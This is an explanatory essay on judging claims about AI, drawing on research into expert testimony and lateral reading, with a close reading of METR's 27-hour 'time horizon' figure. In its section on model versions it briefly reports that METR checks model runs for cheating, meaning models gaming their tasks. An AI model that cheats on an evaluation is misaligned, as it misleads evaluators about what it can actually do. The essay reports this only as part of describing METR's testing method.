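Tully and colleagues argue that this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. It was not because these people thought AI was more capable or more ethical. The link was weaker for tasks that people don't think of as distinctly human. The researchers suggest that companies could aim their marketing at people who know less about AI, and warn that explaining the technology may reduce its appeal.

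People can be willing to use AI without believing what a company says about it. Someone might enjoy a chatbot's poems but doubt a claim that it can replace a doctor. Still, the study's findings give companies a commercial reason to keep AI mysterious, so readers have reason to prefer claims that come with an explanation.

### Knowing about AI and judging claims about it

The tests measure knowledge of AI, and none of GLAT's questions is about how to weigh a company's test result. The closest ones are about checking what a chatbot says, and choosing "check the paper" from a list is easier than finding and reading the paper. A person could get full marks on GLAT and still accept that one model is better than another because it scored 91% and the other scored 90%.

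The best evidence that people can learn to judge claims comes from medicine. Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2017) ran a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools with more than 10,000 children. They randomly chose which schools got a comic book and lessons on judging claims about treatments. Children in those schools learned, for example, that one person's recovery doesn't show that a treatment works, and that a fair test needs a comparison group. Afterwards, 69% of them passed a test of these skills, compared with 27% of children in the other schools. A year later the figures were 80% and 52%.

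The same ideas apply to AI, since a model's score also needs a fair comparison. But the children took a test that matched their lessons. Children who can spot a bad claim about medicine won't necessarily spot one about software. A similar trial with claims about AI would be more useful than another questionnaire on whether people know what a token is.

### Choosing between experts

Even a reader with these skills will meet claims that they have no means of testing. The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote about this situation in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two experts disagree, and a novice who lacks their knowledge has to decide which one to believe. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

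- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- the judgement of people qualified to assess experts, including degrees and other credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Novices often can't follow the arguments, because some of the statements in them make sense only to experts. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them, this is some evidence for the first. But the first expert may simply be a quicker, more fluent debater.

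The decisive argument in a dispute about AI is sometimes simple enough for anybody to follow, though. For example, one test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers included only primes, a flaw people could see without understanding the model. It's worth looking for a point like this before giving up on the arguments.

Goldman argues that a hundred followers who repeat whatever their guru says add nothing to what the guru said. So although counting the experts who agree seems simpler for a novice, the count can overstate the evidence. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and each tester reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If one tester confirms the claim, the odds become 4 to 1 (80 ÷ 20), or 80%. If a second confirms it independently, they become 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

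The philosopher David Coady disagreed with Goldman about followers in *When Experts Disagree* (2006). He argued that a person who will repeat anything an expert says may have chosen that expert carefully, and that the choice is then evidence. This is a fair point about an engineer who compared several testing firms before relying on one. It doesn't help much with news stories that all repeat one press release, because the reporters chose the story and not the expert.

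To judge people by their credentials, a non-specialist needs to know which institutions deserve trust. Credentials can also be in the wrong subject. Finding out whether a language model helps novices in a biology laboratory requires a trial with people there, and a computer scientist who builds language models may know little about running one.

To show how interests can affect findings, Goldman cited research on studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This shows that money can matter a great deal, but not that any one company-funded study is wrong. Judging claims by people's interests is also hard in AI, where nearly everyone has some interest, including outside testers with a product to sell. An interest is better treated as a reason to look for more evidence.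 If people whose interests conflict report the same result, their interests probably didn't produce it.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse but can see whether it happens. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. For example, Artificial Analysis reported that Reflection 70B was worse than its maker said, and a month later the maker's partner published lower scores. Readers who followed the story learned something about each side's reliability without running any software.

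Many claims never get such a clear answer. A source with a good record in one subject may also be less reliable in another. For example, a firm that measures coding skill accurately could still be poor at forecasting AI's effect on jobs.

A more general objection is that a novice may also misjudge track records, credentials and biases. People in a closed group can apply all five tests and still end up trusting only each other. Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argued that ordinary people who don't understand the science can still use the web to find out who has relevant training, who has been dishonest before, and whether most experts agree. Her main example was climate change, where scientists had agreed for years. Her method gives weaker answers about AI, where there is often no settled consensus and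 the latest result may be only a week old.

### Lateral reading

Anderson's method depends on finding out about a source, and people tend to do this badly. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew asked ten professional fact checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford students to evaluate unfamiliar websites. One task was to compare two professional-looking sites, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the other from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away from it over adoption by gay couples.

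All ten fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable, compared with half of the historians and only a fifth of the students. The fact checkers left the sites almost at once, opened new browser tabs, and looked up what others had written about each organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The historians and students mostly read down the page and judged the site by its appearance, references or tone, all of which the site's owner controls.

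Schools can teach students to judge online sources better. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons with 499 students in ordinary American high school classes. Students who had the lessons improved more at judging sources than students who had their usual classes.

Searching can also mislead. In five experiments reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that people who searched the web to check a false or misleading news article soon after it came out became about 19% more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. There may be no good pages about a new false claim yet, and searching for its headline tends to find other sites that repeat it. The fact checkers had an easier task because they were looking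 up organisations with a history, so looking up the source is usually safer than searching for the claim.

News about AI has the same problem of repetition. On 20 November 2026, the site Newsroom America published *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. A note at the end lists two sources, both summaries of a single article in MIT Technology Review. A reader who found all four pages would still have only one reporter's account.

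That article and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) also share a doubtful detail. According to both, METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that AI could complete doubling about every four months. The abstract of the original paper, by a METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. The abstract is better evidence of what METR originally reported than the agreement between the two articles.

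### What the 27 hours mean

The same METR update is a good claim to practise on. METR is the non-profit evaluator that investigated OpenAI's agents. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached a "time horizon" of up to 27 hours. Suppose you then see a headline that AI can now work alone for 27 hours. Six questions help to find out what is behind it:

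1. What did the testers measure?
2. Which version of the model did they test, and how did they set it up?
3. What did they compare it with?
4. Who did the test?
5. What interest do they have in the result?
6. Could anyone repeat it?

The headline gets the first question wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. That length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours might take a model an afternoon.

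METR gets the figure by giving a model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. A simplified version of the curve is

odds of success = time horizon ÷ length of the task

METR estimates for each model how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The formula halves the odds each time the length doubles, which gives these chances for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

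| Length of the task for a skilled person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 33 minutes | 98% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
| 13 hours 30 minutes | 67% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 33% |

On these assumptions, someone who needs the work to be right 80% of the time should give the model tasks shorter than seven hours. The 98% row is much less certain than the others. One of the method's authors estimates, in a note on its limits from METR (2026), that measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

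The 50% figure is also an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped only with the last group.

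A model's success depends as much on the kind of task as on its length. METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the 27-hour figure applies to new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. METR's note reported in January 2026 that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and clicking. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

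METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

Ordinary work seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. Faisal summarises the result as an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The 80% horizon in the table above is 6 hours 45 minutes, which is 45 times as long as nine minutes. The 27-hour figure is not comparable because it is a 50% horizon, which is always longer than an 80% one.

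Naam's own ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He based them on METR-style horizons that he estimated from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, not on METR's November results, although one of his estimates, 26.7 hours, happens to resemble METR's figure. Employees may also give a model tasks that nobody could complete, which is one of the criticisms Naam answers in his post. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but other evidence supports the direction of the gap. Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI describes testing six models on real tasks from Epoch's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee.

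### The version and the baseline

"Up to 27 hours" is the highest result among the public models METR tested. It doesn't apply to every chatbot, or to the cheaper model a company may offer for free. METR chooses the software around each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and has people re-mark those where it finds any.

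METR has also changed the tasks. Its previous set had few long tasks, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours on it was unreliable. Adding the new figure to an old chart would therefore combine results from two different tests.

The human baseline is the least reliable part of the figure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. They start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, so a 27-hour task may take the person who normally does it much less time.

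By January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks, those that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the other 26 (METR, 2026). Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in the November set are also estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, made the horizons 28–47% longer. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the November figure between about 12 and 62 hours. The growth rate was much more stable, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

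This makes METR's trend more trustworthy than any single point on it, and a reader can roughly check the trend. METR's first paper put the horizon of leading models at around 50 minutes in March 2025. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is a factor of 32, or five doublings. That is one doubling every four months, close to the 3.6 months that METR now reports.

Even the trend should be read with care, because multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

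### The testers and the chance to repeat the test

METR doesn't sell AI models, which removes the most obvious reason to exaggerate. But it depends on AI companies for early access to their models and has accepted free use of them. It also studies dangers from advanced AI, and striking results bring attention to organisations that do this. These interests could bias it in different directions, but METR has published much that weakens its own headline claim, including the list of limits and the failed evaluation designs.

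METR's long-run trend turned out to be too cautious. If the seven-month doubling in its first paper had continued, leading models would have reached about six hours by November 2026. METR's new figure is more than four times as high, though the comparison is rough because the test has changed.

METR has published the raw data and analysis code for its earlier results, which allowed Fithian and ErnestScribbler to recalculate them without needing permission. ErnestScribbler also published the code for the new calculation, so readers can check it instead of relying on the writer's credentials.

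Repeating the whole test is harder because some of METR's tasks are private and an outsider would have to pay professionals for days of work on each long task. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change even the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.
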